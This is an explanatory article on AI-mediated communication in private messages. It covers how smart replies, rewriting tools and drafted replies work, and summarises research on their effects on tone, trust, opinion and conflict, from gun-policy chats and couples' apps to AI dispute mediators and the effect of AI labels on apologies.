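# How AI writing assistance in private messages shapes tone, opinion and conflict

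## How messaging apps suggest, rewrite and draft private messages

Several large messaging and email apps can now write some or all of a person's private messages. Depending on the app, the software offers a short answer to tap, finishes a sentence, changes the style of a draft or writes a whole reply based on the conversation so far. The sender normally approves the text before sending it, and the recipient usually sees no sign that software helped write it.

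When an app uses AI to suggest, rewrite or draft a person's messages, researchers call it AI-mediated communication. Hancock, Naaman and Levy defined the term in *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020) as communication between people in which a computational agent changes, extends or generates messages on behalf of one of them to "accomplish communication or interpersonal goals". The definition excludes asking Siri about the weather, because Siri does not stand in for another person, and ranking a news feed, because that affects communication only indirectly.

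That still covers everything from spelling correction to automatic birthday greetings, so Hancock and colleagues proposed several dimensions for sorting the tools. Magnitude is how much of the message the software changes, and autonomy is how far it works without the sender's supervision. The optimisation goal is the effect the tool's makers want its messages to have, such as sounding trustworthy or funny. Finally, a tool may serve the sender, as all those described below do, or the receiver, as a summary of unread messages does.

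### One cancelled dinner, four kinds of assistance

Suppose a friend writes at 5 p.m., "So sorry, can't do dinner tonight, work is a mess. Another time?" It is the friend's third cancellation in a month, and the recipient is a little annoyed.

A smart reply is a short answer that the app writes and the user can send with one tap. Three buttons under the friend's message might read "No problem!", "Sure, another time" and "Oh no, that's a shame". None of them mentions the other two cancellations, so anyone who wants to bring those up has to type. Hancock and colleagues thought that the sender keeps substantial agency, because they can ignore the buttons or edit the text. They also pointed out that the options prime the sender's wording even when the sender taps none of them.

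Autocomplete suggests text to continue what the user is typing, as Gmail's Smart Compose does. When someone types "No worries, but I was", for example, grey letters propose "looking forward to it". The user has set the direction, mainly with the word "but", and the software supplies a likely ending. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), a study of email on phones, describes earlier work in which Fu and colleagues compared suggestions of single sentences with suggestions of whole emails. Users who received whole emails acted as editors and finished faster, while sentence suggestions left users with a stronger sense of agency and led them to write more original content. The 2025 study then tried combining the two, with sentence suggestions first and an optional pass over the entire email afterwards, so these kinds of assistance can overlap.

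With a rewriting tool, the user writes a draft and gets it back in another tone or wording. In an invented example, someone annoyed about a cancelled dinner types "fine. third time this month though", chooses "supportive" from a menu and receives something like "No worries at all, hope work calms down soon!" In principle, the tool changes only how the user's message is expressed, but this rewrite also removes the complaint.

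A drafted reply is a whole answer that a language model composes from the conversation so far. The user may have typed nothing, or only an instruction. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (2026) describes a sample prompt from OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT access to Apple's Messages app. The prompt asked ChatGPT to check the user's calendar and reply to someone with free times for dinner next week. The model then supplies the wording and part of the content, including which evenings to offer and how eager to sound. Given a friend's cancellation, it would probably produce a cheerful list of dates, regardless of whether the user was annoyed.

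The sender's control does not shrink steadily from suggested replies to rewrites to full drafts. The AI writes all of a smart reply, but the reply is too short to commit anyone to much. A rewrite starts from the sender's own thought, though the AI can change every word.

### How Google's Smart Reply arrived at three answers

*Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-documented of these systems, an old one that Google ran in Inbox, its email app at the time. The researchers had found that about a quarter of email replies were no longer than 20 tokens (words and punctuation marks), and they wanted to save people from typing those replies on a phone.

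The app first ran each incoming email through a filter, a small neural network that estimated the probability that the user would answer it from a phone. The network used the email's words and social signals, such as whether the user had answered the sender before. If the probability was below a threshold, the app showed no suggestions. The filter was meant to screen out newsletters, automatic updates and messages that a short answer would not suit, such as those with open-ended questions or sensitive topics. About 11% of messages passed the filter.

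Next came scoring. The system used an LSTM, a type of neural network that reads text one token at a time. Having read the original message *o*, the network could assign a probability to any candidate reply *r* with tokens r₁ to rₘ:

P(r | o) = P(r₁ | o) × P(r₂ | o, r₁) × … × P(rₘ | o, r₁, …, rₘ₋₁)

To score the candidate reply "No problem!", the network estimates how likely a reply to this email is to start with "No", then how likely "problem" is to come next, and so on, and multiplies these probabilities. Google trained the network on its users' own mail, adjusting it to make the replies people had actually sent as probable as possible. A high score therefore means that people often answer such an email this way. The score doesn't measure whether the reply is kind or reflects what this sender thinks.

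The same network could also compose replies freely, one token at a time, and Kannan and colleagues published some sensible examples. They left that version out of the product because people commonly send replies such as "thanks hon!" and "Leave me alone", which Google did not want to suggest to someone answering their boss. Banning particular words would not have been enough, since people can be offensive using ordinary words.

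The engineers restricted the network to an approved set of replies. They collected a few million of the most frequent anonymised sentences from users' replies and merged those that differed only superficially. Then they sorted the sentences by intent, starting with 100 hand-made groups, such as thanks or "sounds good", each with a few examples. An algorithm extended these labels to other sentences that shared words and phrases with the examples, and it proposed new groups for the rest. Human raters checked whether the top sentences in each group belonged there. To search the set quickly, the system built candidate replies word by word and kept only the most promising beginnings at each step. When it kept 16 beginnings, it found the same best answer as an exhaustive search 93% of the time.

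The last step was to vary the suggestions. Kannan and colleagues gave the example of an email asking "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?" Although the system penalised replies that would fit almost any email, the ten highest-scoring candidates were all ways of saying yes. The app therefore never showed two replies with the same intent. In addition, if at least one of the top two replies was clearly affirmative and none of the top three was negative, the system searched again among negative replies only and put the highest-scoring one in third place. In this example, the user saw "Sure, I'll be there.", "Yes, I can." and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow." A similar rule inserted a positive reply when all the candidates were refusals.

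The network scored refusals low, perhaps because people who decline tend to do it less bluntly. The engineers overrode the scores and forced a refusal into the suggestions because they wanted "to give the user a real choice". This was an editorial decision about what a person should be able to say with one tap, and it was popular. A fifth of the suggestions that people used came from the third position, and the click rate fell by about 7.5% in relative terms when Google switched the variety rules off. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) describes Google's next version, which keeps the filter and the forced refusal, but the paper concentrates on the selection step. Later researchers found that the suggestions leaned positive even with the forced refusal, and the argument that they make conversations warmer starts from that finding.

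### What changes with a language model

A present-day language model also produces a reply token by token, and the formula above still describes it. But instead of a single email, *o* can now include the whole thread, an instruction such as "make this supportive", and whatever further instructions the app's maker has added out of the user's sight. The model also isn't limited to an approved set of replies, so it can mention the dinner, the friend's job and the two earlier cancellations, or leave all of them out.

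Language models change the point at which a company controls what its users are offered. In 2016 the Inbox system generated about 12,900 different suggestions a day, in 376 groups of meaning, and one employee could have read them all. Nobody can read in advance everything a language model might write, so the company has to control it through training, a hidden instruction and filters on the output. Adding a few words to that instruction can shift the tone of every draft the app produces, and users would not see that the instruction had changed.

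Hancock had raised the underlying worry when the tools were still simple. In an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, he said the agent is supposed to work for the sender and asked, if it belongs to Google, "does it have a separate interest adverse to my ..." When a tool chose replies from a fixed list, an outsider who obtained the list could at least have begun to answer that question.

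### From Allo to ChatGPT

Google soon extended smart replies from Inbox to Allo, a chat app it launched in 2016 and has since closed, and to Gmail in 2017. Kannan and colleagues reported that the system assisted with 10% of all replies sent from phones in Inbox. The figure usually cited for Gmail in 2017 is 12% of messages. Both figures are old and cover only canned replies in email, so they can't be used to estimate how many private messages contain machine-written text today.

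WhatsApp came to the field much later, announcing a rewriting tool in August 2025 in *Get the Tone of Your Message Right with Private Writing Help* (2025). The user starts a message, taps a pencil icon and gets alternative versions back. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp Launches AI Writing Help Tool Powered by Private Processing* listed the options at launch as rephrase, professional, funny, supportive and proofread. Seven months later, WhatsApp's *New Feature Roundup* (2026) reported that Writing Help could now draft a suggested response from the conversation, so users no longer had to write a message for it to rework. Both versions run on Private Processing, which WhatsApp says prevents it and its owner, Meta, from reading the messages.

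Apple's Smart Reply does not quite fit the definition given above. According to Apple, tapping a suggested reply in the keyboard puts a draft in the text field, which the user can refine before sending. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Gains Smarter Writing Tools in iOS 27* (2026) reported that Apple announced a new version in June 2026 that draws on the user's writing style, whereas the old one offered generic replies. Messages also gained one-tap suggestions based on the content of the chat. For example, when a contact asks for photos, the app offers to search the library for them (MacRumors, *Apple Intelligence Introduces Contextual Call and Messages Features*, 2026).

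Google also seems to be developing suggested replies that match the tone of a conversation. Schenck and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Google Messages is working on personalized Smart Replies*, found an option to choose between these and basic replies in a November test version of the app. The code is unfinished, and Google may never release the feature. Google Messages already lets users edit a smart reply before sending it and has a more hands-on writing feature, Magic Compose.

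Personalisation matters because recipients can sometimes tell that a generic suggestion isn't the sender's own writing. A reply based on the sender's habits is harder to spot, though so far the evidence for this is a newspaper column about one couple, which cannot show how often recipients miss such replies. Tech Times UK's *Wife Tests AI Replies on Her Husband* (2026) retells how the Guardian writer Polly Hudson answered her husband's texts with whatever her iPhone suggested. He did not notice, even when she sent "You're a classic!", which was nothing like her usual style. Later the phone proposed a message ending in a nickname that only she uses for him.

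Of these tools, ChatGPT's plugin for Apple Messages, released in August 2026, does the most. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) reports that it can search old conversations, summarise group chats, draft replies and send them from a Mac. In Hancock and colleagues' terms, this is a limited increase in autonomy, because each message sent requires approval, according to iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026).

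The features differ in what they read and in how a user comes to have them.

| Feature | What it reads | On by default? | What the recipient sees | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp Writing Help | The draft, once the user taps the pencil; the conversation, for a drafted reply | No | An ordinary message | WhatsApp, WABetaInfo |
| Apple's Smart Reply | The incoming message and, in iOS 27, the user's writing style | Comes with Apple Intelligence, the company's bundle of AI features | An ordinary message | Apple, MacRumors |
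| Google's personalised smart replies (unreleased) | The chat, apparently | Unknown | Unknown | Schenck and AssembleDebug |
| ChatGPT in Apple Messages | Any thread that the user's request calls for | No; the user installs it and grants three system permissions | An ordinary message, and no notice that ChatGPT has access to the chat | Sataua |

"On by default" is less clear-cut than it appears in the table. Hudson said that Apple's suggestions arrived with a software update and kept appearing after she had tried to switch them off. In a thread on Apple's support forum, *How do you turn off "smart replies" for macOS/iOS Messages?*, one user could find no way to disable them except by turning off Apple Intelligence entirely, and was not sure that even this worked. These are complaints from only two customers, and the cause may just be a badly placed setting. Still, people who never looked for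 an assistant can find three suggested replies under a personal message.

Only the sender opts in. The friend who cancelled dinner agreed to nothing, yet the assistant uses the friend's message to draft the reply. The ChatGPT plugin can draw on years of conversation. OpenAI told Sataua that ChatGPT reads messages only when a request calls for them, and that the content stays on the user's computer by default. The security specialist Paul Walsh objected that the people he writes to "will never be notified". Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout thought calling the plugin spyware was a little too strong, since the user has to grant access, but he also saw a significant risk.

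### Wording, relationship and opinion

An AI writing assistant might change the wording of a message, the relationship between the two people, or what one of them believes. It is easy to measure only the wording and then make unsupported claims about the relationship or beliefs.

Wording is the easy part to assess because the text is available. Software can score its sentiment (how positive or negative the language is), and readers can judge its stance (what position it takes on an issue and how strongly). The supportive rewrite of "fine. third time this month though" would score as more positive than the draft, but that score describes only the wording.

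To learn whether the friend then feels forgiven, or trusts the sender more, a researcher has to study the two people. Warmer words might help, do nothing, or do harm if the friend suspects where they came from. Hancock and colleagues suggested that readers who know that software reshapes messages may stop treating style as a clue to the person behind it. They also suggested that readers may instead keep holding the sender responsible for every word, much as people blame the writer and not the spellchecker for a misspelling.

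Suppose a woman who firmly opposes rent control is texting her brother about a vote on it, and she accepts a suggested ending that makes her sound undecided. The suggestion has changed the stance of her message but may not have changed her attitude. The only way to find out is to ask her, preferably along with similar people who wrote without help. There is some reason to think her attitude could shift to match her message. Earlier research on online communication found that presenting themselves in a certain way changes how people see themselves, an effect known as identity shift. Hancock and colleagues considered it unclear whether this still happens when a machine has modified the message.

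One view of AI writing assistants is that they make conversations warmer and calmer, and another is that they damage trust and make conflicts worse. Some researchers argue that assistance changes what writers think; others reply that any such effect is small outside the laboratory. Much of the disagreement is about whether senders notice when an assistant has changed their meaning, whether anyone outside a private conversation could detect that an assistant was steering it, and how to measure an assistant's neutrality.

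## The case that assistance makes conversations warmer and calmer

People are often less kind in writing than they mean to be. Someone whose friend cancels for the third time, at the end of a long day, may feel sympathy as well as annoyance, but an annoyed reply is quicker to write. If the phone suggests "Oh no, hope work calms down", many people would send it and mean it. The friend, who expected a cold reply, gets a warm one and answers warmly.

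The strongest optimistic case requires only that the suggestions be kinder than what people would have typed, that people accept them, and that recipients respond kindly in turn. The software doesn't have to improve anyone's character or change anyone's mind. The benefit should be greatest in arguments, when considerate wording would help most and angry people find it hardest to produce.

### Suggested replies lean positive

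Suggested replies leaned positive in the older systems that researchers examined. In *I Can't Reply with That*, Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues (2021) cite a small study of Allo, Google's former chat app, in which 43.8% of the suggested replies were positive and 3.95% were negative. They also describe an experiment in which people wrote more positive restaurant reviews when the predictive text had a positive bias. The experiment matters more for the optimistic view because it concerns what people wrote, not just what the software suggested.

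Some of the positive slant comes from people. Linguists have long observed that we use positive words more often than negative ones, and a system trained on sent messages will reproduce that pattern.

Positive wording isn't always kind, or even sensible. For example, Robertson and colleagues tested the reply "You are fantastic!" to a coworker who had promised to send attachments later in the day.

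### Smart replies between strangers

Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, built their own chat app to study how smart replies affect both people in a conversation. They recruited 219 pairs of strangers from Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, and asked each pair to agree on three changes the site could make to handle unfairly rejected work better. The conversations averaged just under seven minutes and 21 messages.

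The researchers decided at random, separately for each person, whether Google's smart replies would appear on screen. Participants didn't know whether their partner had smart replies, or whether a message they received was one. Smart replies made up 14.3% of the messages sent, and people who had them sent 10.2% more messages per minute. Afterwards, everyone rated their partner.

The obvious way to analyse those ratings would be to compare partners who tapped many smart replies with partners who tapped few. But people who keep tapping "Sounds good!" may be agreeable people anyway. Hohenstein and colleagues therefore used a method called instrumental variables, which relies on the random assignment. Since chance alone decided which partners had the buttons, those partners were no nicer on average than the others. If they still got better ratings, the buttons must have been responsible. Many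 of them hardly touched the buttons, however, so the last step is to divide the difference in ratings by the difference in use:

effect of use = (average rating of partners with buttons − average rating of partners without) ÷ (share of smart replies in messages from partners with buttons − share from partners without)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that partners with smart-reply buttons scored 2 points higher than partners without them and sent a tenth of their messages by tapping a button. The estimate would be 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20 points, the predicted gain for a partner who went from sending no smart replies to sending only smart replies.

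The method works only if the buttons affected the other person solely through the smart replies their partner sent. That's plausible, since nobody could see their partner's screen, but it would be wrong if reading the suggestions also changed what partners typed themselves, as Hancock and colleagues thought might happen. Hohenstein and colleagues found no significant change in the sentiment of typed messages when people had the buttons, though they could have missed a small one.

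Actual use of smart replies raised a partner's ratings. A partner who sent only smart replies would score 15.66 points higher for cooperation than one who sent none, and 21.79 points higher for affiliation, which is roughly how warm and friendly they seemed. People don't converse that way, and the researchers dropped six pairs for coming close to it. At the typical level of use, the gain in affiliation is about 3.1 points (21.79 × 0.143), though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 5.

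Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well each of 16 adjectives described their partner, and the researchers combined the ratings with a formula. The 3.1-point gain is in the combined score, not on the 1-to-7 scale. The article doesn't state the combined score's range, and without it nobody can tell whether the gain is large or small.

The effect on cooperation is easier to judge. Participants answered seven questions, again on a scale from 1 to 7. The size of the reported errors makes sense only if the researchers added up the answers, which gives a score between 7 and 49. On that scale, typical use raises the score by about 2.2 points, or 5% of the range. That's modest, but it came from one or two tapped messages in a short chat.

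The optimistic view also predicts that warmth will spread, and some direct evidence supports this. When one partner used more smart replies, the other person's messages became more positive, even when the researchers counted only the messages that person had typed. The shift was tiny, about 0.03 at typical use on a sentiment scale from −1 to 1.

After the chat, Hohenstein and colleagues explained smart replies to participants and asked how often they thought their partner had used them. Unlike actual use, suspected use was associated with worse ratings. The more use people suspected, the less cooperative and friendly, and the more dominant, they rated their partner, even after the researchers adjusted for actual use. Most suspicions were inaccurate, with a correlation of only 0.22 between perceived and actual use. The result also doesn't show that suspicion lowers ratings, because someone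 who found their partner curt or vague may have concluded afterwards that the partner had used smart replies. Still, the gains from actual use came when nobody could see who was using the tool, and the researchers think open use would undermine them. Penalties for messages with an AI label are part of the case against assistance.

### When the suggestions turn sour

Hohenstein and colleagues tested whether suggestions can also make a conversation colder, using another 291 pairs from Mechanical Turk. Both people in a pair saw Google's smart replies, only positive replies such as "I like it", only negative replies such as "No you are not", or no suggestions. The app picked the positive and negative replies at random from a list, so they often didn't fit what the other person had said.

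People tapped the negative suggestions anyway. Conversations with negative suggestions were about a third of a standard deviation more negative than those with either positive suggestions or Google's. This small to medium effect is evidence against the idea that people accept only words they already mean.

Google's replies, despite their slant and fluency, did not make conversations significantly more positive than having no suggestions, which is the more awkward result for the optimistic view. They did about as well as the deliberately positive set. However, the researchers told everyone who had suggestions that AI was supplying them, while the control group heard only about a standard messaging system, which complicates the comparison. Knowing about the AI may have made people slightly less warm and cancelled out some of the benefit.

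When the researchers removed the smart replies from the transcripts, the differences between the groups almost disappeared. The negative suggestions had added negative sentences to the conversation without making what people typed themselves noticeably more negative. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that a partner's smart replies made typed messages more positive. Both findings could be true, because an experiment of this size could miss a shift as small as 0.03. But if the effect is that small, the idea that people respond in kind is only weak support for the claim that tapped replies improve conversations.

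### The right reply depends on who is asking

Strangers on Mechanical Turk have no shared history that AI assistance could misjudge. To study how the relationship matters, Robertson and colleagues interviewed 15 employees of a large technology company and then paid 259 people to judge 132 pairs of emails and short replies. Most of the replies came from a commercial email service, some of them lightly edited. The researchers kept the texts the same but changed the sender, who could be a coworker, supervisor, sibling, parent, friend or mentor.

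Judges would have sent 39.6% of the replies unchanged to a parent and 35.6% to a supervisor, a small gap that came from changing only the label above the same words. The relationship mattered more for slangy or curt replies, which judges were 5% to 11% less likely to send to people at work than to friends and family.

The judges could also correct the replies, and their corrections are more informative than the ratings. They were seven times as likely to add words as to remove them. They toned down gushing replies, and one said "amazing" seemed over the top. When a refusal was blunt, they added an apology or a reason. An interviewee had also said that people usually explain why they are saying no. A one-tap refusal can't include the person's reason, because the system has no information about it.

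Robertson and colleagues also listed ways in which a pleasant suggestion can do harm. A person taps "Yes, it was perfect" when asked whether a talk was any good, or "Yes, absolutely" when asked to work over the weekend. If a friend asks whether they are feeling better, tapping "Yes, doing great!" is easier than typing that they feel awful. All of these exchanges would score well for sentiment. The judges were reacting to invented emails and the suggestions date from 2019, so today's assistants, which can read the whole thread, probably make fewer crude mistakes about tone, though they still have no information about whether the user is feeling better.

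### Rephrasing an argument about guns

The evidence that assistance helps is stronger for conflict, where the tools do more than suggest cheerful phrases. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues recruited 1,574 Americans in October 2022 and paired people who wanted stricter gun laws with people who didn't for an online chat about gun policy. In about two-thirds of the pairs, one person had an assistant running on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI.

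The assistant stepped in at that person's first message of more than four words and at every other turn after that. It held the message back and offered three alternatives in random order. One restated the partner's point to show that the sender had understood it, another acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate without agreeing with it, and the third made the message more polite. The sender could pick one, edit it, or send the original, and the partner saw only the message that was sent.

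Suppose the partner has written that they keep a gun because the police are forty minutes away. The sender types, "What a pathetic excuse. People like you are the reason kids keep getting shot." An assistant of this kind might suggest the following versions, which are invented to illustrate each technique.

| Technique | What the partner would read | What happens to the sender's point |
|---|---|---|
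| Restate | "So you keep a gun because help would take forty minutes to arrive. I still think guns in homes are part of why kids get shot." | The insult goes; the argument stays and now answers what the partner said |
| Validate | "I can see how much your family's safety matters to you. I worry about safety too, especially for kids." | The insult goes, and so does the claim that guns at home cause deaths |
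| Soften | "I'm not convinced by that, to be honest. I think having so many guns around is part of why kids get shot." | The insult goes; the disagreement stays in plain view |

People accepted about two-thirds of the rephrasings they were offered. Of those, 40% were polite versions, 30% were restatements and 30% were validations. Partners of people who had received at least one set of suggestions rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in comparable chats without the assistant, on questions such as whether they felt heard and understood. Their willingness to respect political opponents in general was also 2.5 points higher, and about 6 points higher in chats that ran the full length. The senders also became more respectful of opponents, but they didn't rate the conversation any higher. That makes sense, because the assistant was helping them understand their partners,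 who had no such help.

People's views on gun policy moved no further in chats with the assistant than in chats without it. Argyle and colleagues welcomed this result because they wanted to improve the conversation without persuading anyone. It also counts against the idea that people felt better about the chat because one side had given way.

This is the best single piece of evidence for the optimistic view, because the researchers assigned the assistant at random, the subject was one that divides Americans, and the person who benefited didn't know about the tool. But only 44% of participants were in chats that lasted the full intended length. The larger figure of 6 points comes from people who stayed, and it is reliable only if the suggestions didn't affect who left. The assistant also stepped in on a schedule, regardless of tone, so many of the messages it rephrased weren't hostile. And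 the researchers found no trace of the effects when they contacted people again nearly three months later.

The researchers also found that the rephrasings hadn't changed the subject of the messages. But their check can't detect a change in how strongly the sender argues. All three versions in the table would count as being about gun violence or safety, even though one of them leaves out the sender's argument.

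### Couples and the pause before sending

Unlike two strangers arguing about guns, a couple can't close the chat window and forget each other. In *SpeakSoftly*, Chan, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested a chat app made for couples. The app draws on nonviolent communication, a method from the psychologist Marshall Rosenberg. Speakers describe what happened without judging it, say what they feel and need, and then make a specific request.

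A language model reads each message before the app delivers it. If the model finds a personal judgement, a label, a command or an accusation, the app holds the message back and shows a pop-up that only the sender can see. The sender can rewrite the message or skip the warning. The designers left out a button that swaps in the suggested text because they wanted people to find their own words. A separate button gives the user an analysis of what each partner seems to feel and need, based on the last 20 messages.

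Chan and colleagues tested three versions of the app against no intervention. The simplest was a bare warning that read "Verbal aggression detected". The neutral guide added suggestions in a flat tone, while the empathetic guide phrased them warmly and rewarded revisions with points and thumbs-up emojis. Couples discussed real, moderately serious disagreements for up to 16 minutes at a time, then rated how they had communicated. On a seven-point scale, where higher scores meant less aggression and better communication, the median was 5.00 with no intervention, 5.29 with the bare warning and 5.71 with either guide. The bare warning's gain was not statistically significant.

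The difference between a warning and a suggestion fits the optimistic argument well. People in a quarrel need something else to say, as well as a warning that they are being harsh. One participant said a pop-up stopped them as they were about to send something very aggressive. Another said they hadn't realised their words were harsh until the assistant pointed it out.

The numbers are much less reliable than those from the gun study. They come from 31 people who reported on their own behaviour and knew which version they were using. No one counted the aggressive messages. The participants were mostly young, often quarrelled by text, and had volunteered because they wanted to do better. Only seven couples completed a four-week phase of using the app for conflicts as they arose, too few for the researchers to run statistics on. In interviews, several people said they preferred the neutral guide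 in a real fight because they had no patience for long, sympathetic paragraphs. One participant worried that detailed help would make couples "lose our own words, thoughts, and personality".

Apps for separated parents use a similar idea. OurFamilyWizard, for example, can flag hostile wording before a parent sends a message. The weak result for a bare warning is a reason to doubt that a flag alone does much, but Chan and colleagues' study can't settle the question because the couples in it were still together and wanted to get on. Separated parents may no longer be trying to get on. They may also be writing with a future court hearing in mind, which would give them a reason to heed the flag whatever the other parent feels.

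### AI mediators in disputes

The tools described so far each help one person write, whereas a mediator speaks openly to both sides and tries to bring them to a settlement. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) compared a language model in this role with untrained people and with no mediator.

The dispute was about a basketball jersey. The buyer thought the seller had sent the wrong one and wanted a refund, the seller thought the buyer had misread the listing, and each had posted a bad review of the other. All 164 participants played the seller. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the buyer, because the researchers wanted a buyer who would reliably provoke a quarrel. Participants learned only afterwards that the buyer was an AI model.

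After the AI mediator's messages, the share of negative emotion in the seller's language fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. It did not fall significantly after messages from human mediators. The AI also proposed trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the humans. One human mediator wrote that both sides would have to make some compromises, while the AI set out two complete deals and asked whether either would work.

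Calmer sellers did not clearly settle more often. Negotiations broke down in 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one, and differences this small could easily have arisen by chance. The AI may have helped people find better deals when their priorities differed enough to make such deals possible, but the effect on the two sides' combined score fell just short of statistical significance.

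The result on emotion needs some caution as well. Another language model scored the emotions, and Hale and Gratch checked its scores against human judgements. They found moderate agreement for anger but almost none for fear and sadness, and the negative score combined all three. The human mediators were crowdworkers with a page of instructions, so the comparison provides little evidence about professionals. The buyer was a machine, so the study couldn't show whether a human buyer would have calmed down too.

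### Who people go on talking to

If assistance makes disagreement more bearable, people might stop avoiding those they disagree with, which would be a bigger benefit than making a few conversations more pleasant. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026) looked for this effect in an experiment with 711 people. Participants discussed a controversial topic in groups of three or four, for four rounds of three minutes. After each round they could stay, join another group or start a new one.

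Some participants wrote without help, while others received suggestions from GPT-4o. In some sessions, the researchers told GPT-4o to reinforce the user's stance, "even if it is divisive". In others, it also received the other group members' views, and the researchers told it to acknowledge their points and look for common ground while staying consistent with the user's own opinion.

The researchers measured how strongly people sorted into groups by opinion, using the correlation between the opinions of people in the same group. A value of 1 would mean that everyone was grouped with people who thought exactly as they did, and a value near 0 would mean that opinion had nothing to do with the grouping. The correlation fell by 0.135 over the session when the AI's suggestions took other people's views into account, but stayed level or rose slightly without AI help. Suggestions based only on the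 user's own stance didn't reduce it, and the groups' average opinions drifted further apart with those suggestions than with no AI.

The same model, in the same app, produced either integration or a wider gap depending on a few lines of instruction that users never saw. This makes it hard to conclude that AI assistance in itself makes conversations warmer. Most writing tools work from what the user wants to say, so they are closer to the version that didn't help.

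This experiment also better supports the idea that warmth spreads. Even the messages that people with conciliatory suggestions wrote themselves were more positive than those of people without help. They had seen both friendly suggestions and friendly messages from others, so it's unclear which influenced them. Huq and colleagues later ran more sessions in which people saw only on-screen advice to acknowledge others' points and find common ground. Tone improved a little, but people sorted themselves by opinion as before. As with the couples, ready-made wording had more effect than advice, but the advice sessions took place months after the others, so people weren't randomly assigned between the two.

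Participants in this experiment could leave a group without penalty after three minutes, and about a third did so after each round. People messaging privately can't replace a relative that easily. In families and long friendships, they might instead answer less often or avoid certain subjects, and the experiment didn't measure anything like that.

### Calmer words and the dispute underneath

Across these experiments, tone improved more reliably than any other outcome. The tools may be good mainly at improving tone. Politeness may also hide a disagreement without settling it.

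Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025), in *From Moderation to Mediation*, inserted a language model's attempts at mediation into hostile Reddit arguments and had another model simulate how the users would have replied. The simulated users wrote fewer insults and exclamation marks but argued almost as much as before. Simulated replies are poor evidence of how angry people behave, but the result matches the jersey dispute, where sellers sounded less negative and the rate of deadlock didn't clearly change.

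That is enough for some conversations. The people who argued about guns were not going to settle gun policy in twelve messages, and Argyle and colleagues defined success as feeling understood rather than agreeing. Two relatives who vote differently may only want to talk about politics without damaging their relationship.

A calmer tone is not enough when one person wants the other to do something. Suppose a friend cancels plans again and an assistant turns "fine. third time this month though" into "No worries at all". The friend then has no reason to think anything is wrong. The annoyance may fade, in which case the tool has prevented a pointless quarrel, or it may build up until the fifth cancellation. Some of the people Chan and colleagues interviewed before building their app had tried to stay calm in arguments without software. One said he had given up because holding back made him feel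 wronged. If restraint can feel like that when people choose it themselves, a tool that makes it effortless could leave them with grievances they never voiced.

A ten-minute chat between strangers can't show which of these happens, because neither person will have to deal with a fifth cancellation. Strangers also don't know how the other person normally writes, so they can't tell when a reply is unusually gracious. A friend of ten years could, and might take it as a sign of real anger.

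The method behind SpeakSoftly does at least suggest a way to rewrite messages that avoids the problem. A message that followed its steps might read, "That's the third dinner you've had to cancel this month, and I was looking forward to it. Can we pick a night you're sure about?" This is calmer than the original draft, and the friend still learns that something is wrong.

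## The case that assistance damages trust and worsens conflict

If a friend who has cancelled three dinners writes "I'm so sorry, I know I keep doing this", the recipient learns little from the wording. They want to know whether the friend is really sorry, and they judge that partly by how much effort the message must have taken. Someone who doesn't care is unlikely to spend ten minutes at the end of a bad day looking for the right way to apologise.

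A tool that produces the same sentence in two seconds takes that evidence away. The friend may be just as sorry as before, but an indifferent friend could now send an equally good apology, and the recipient can't tell them apart. The strongest case against AI assistance rests on this loss, which grows as the software improves because a well-written message then proves less about the person who sent it.

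### What an AI label does to an apology

*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested this idea with 399 people in the United States. Participants imagined planning a neighbourhood fair with a friend called John. In the first experiment, people at a community meeting harshly criticised the plan. John then sent a text, apologising if the criticism was of his suggestions or blaming the participant if it was of theirs. Half the participants also saw the line "parts of this message were written with the help of AI".

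The 119 people in the first experiment answered two questions on a scale from 1 to 9: how likely a warm person would be to write as John did, and how likely a cold person would be to do so. The researchers combined the answers into a score:

signal validity for warmth = rating for a warm person ÷ (rating for a warm person + rating for a cold person)

A score near 1 suggests a warm sender, a score near 0 suggests a cold one, and 0.5 means the message doesn't help the reader tell which. John's apology scored 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it, so the labeled apology no longer gave readers evidence that he was warm. The blaming message's score rose from 0.39 to 0.50 with the label, but that change was not statistically significant.

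In the second experiment, another 280 people rated John's warmth from 1 to 7. Khadpe and colleagues added two messages for a version of the story in which the fair succeeded, one thanking the participant and one boasting.

| John's message | Warmth without label | Warmth with AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

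The drops for thanks and apologies are large, at roughly 0.9 and 1.3 standard deviations. The small rises for boasting and blaming could easily be due to chance.

The label hurt John in only some of the four cases, which suggests that people don't simply dislike anyone who uses AI. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that the label makes a message weaker evidence of the sender's moral character, whether the message is kind or unkind. Their data clearly show that the label reduces the credit a sender gets for a kind message. The evidence that it also makes an unkind message seem less cold is only a trend that was not significant in either experiment. John's boast and blame scored near the middle of the warmth scale even without the label, so there was little coldness for it to reduce.

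When the researchers asked why John had used AI, participants most often said he needed help finding the words, and very few mentioned bad character. But they rated him as less competent when they saw the label (4.09 on a seven-point scale) than when they didn't (4.70). ChatGPT had generated all the messages, so participants who saw no label were crediting John with an apology he hadn't written.

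How much this matters should depend on what the recipient already believes. A score of 0.75 means, roughly, that readers thought a warm person three times as likely as a cold one to send the apology. By Bayes' rule, the reader should then multiply their earlier odds by three:

odds that John is warm, after the apology = odds before × 3

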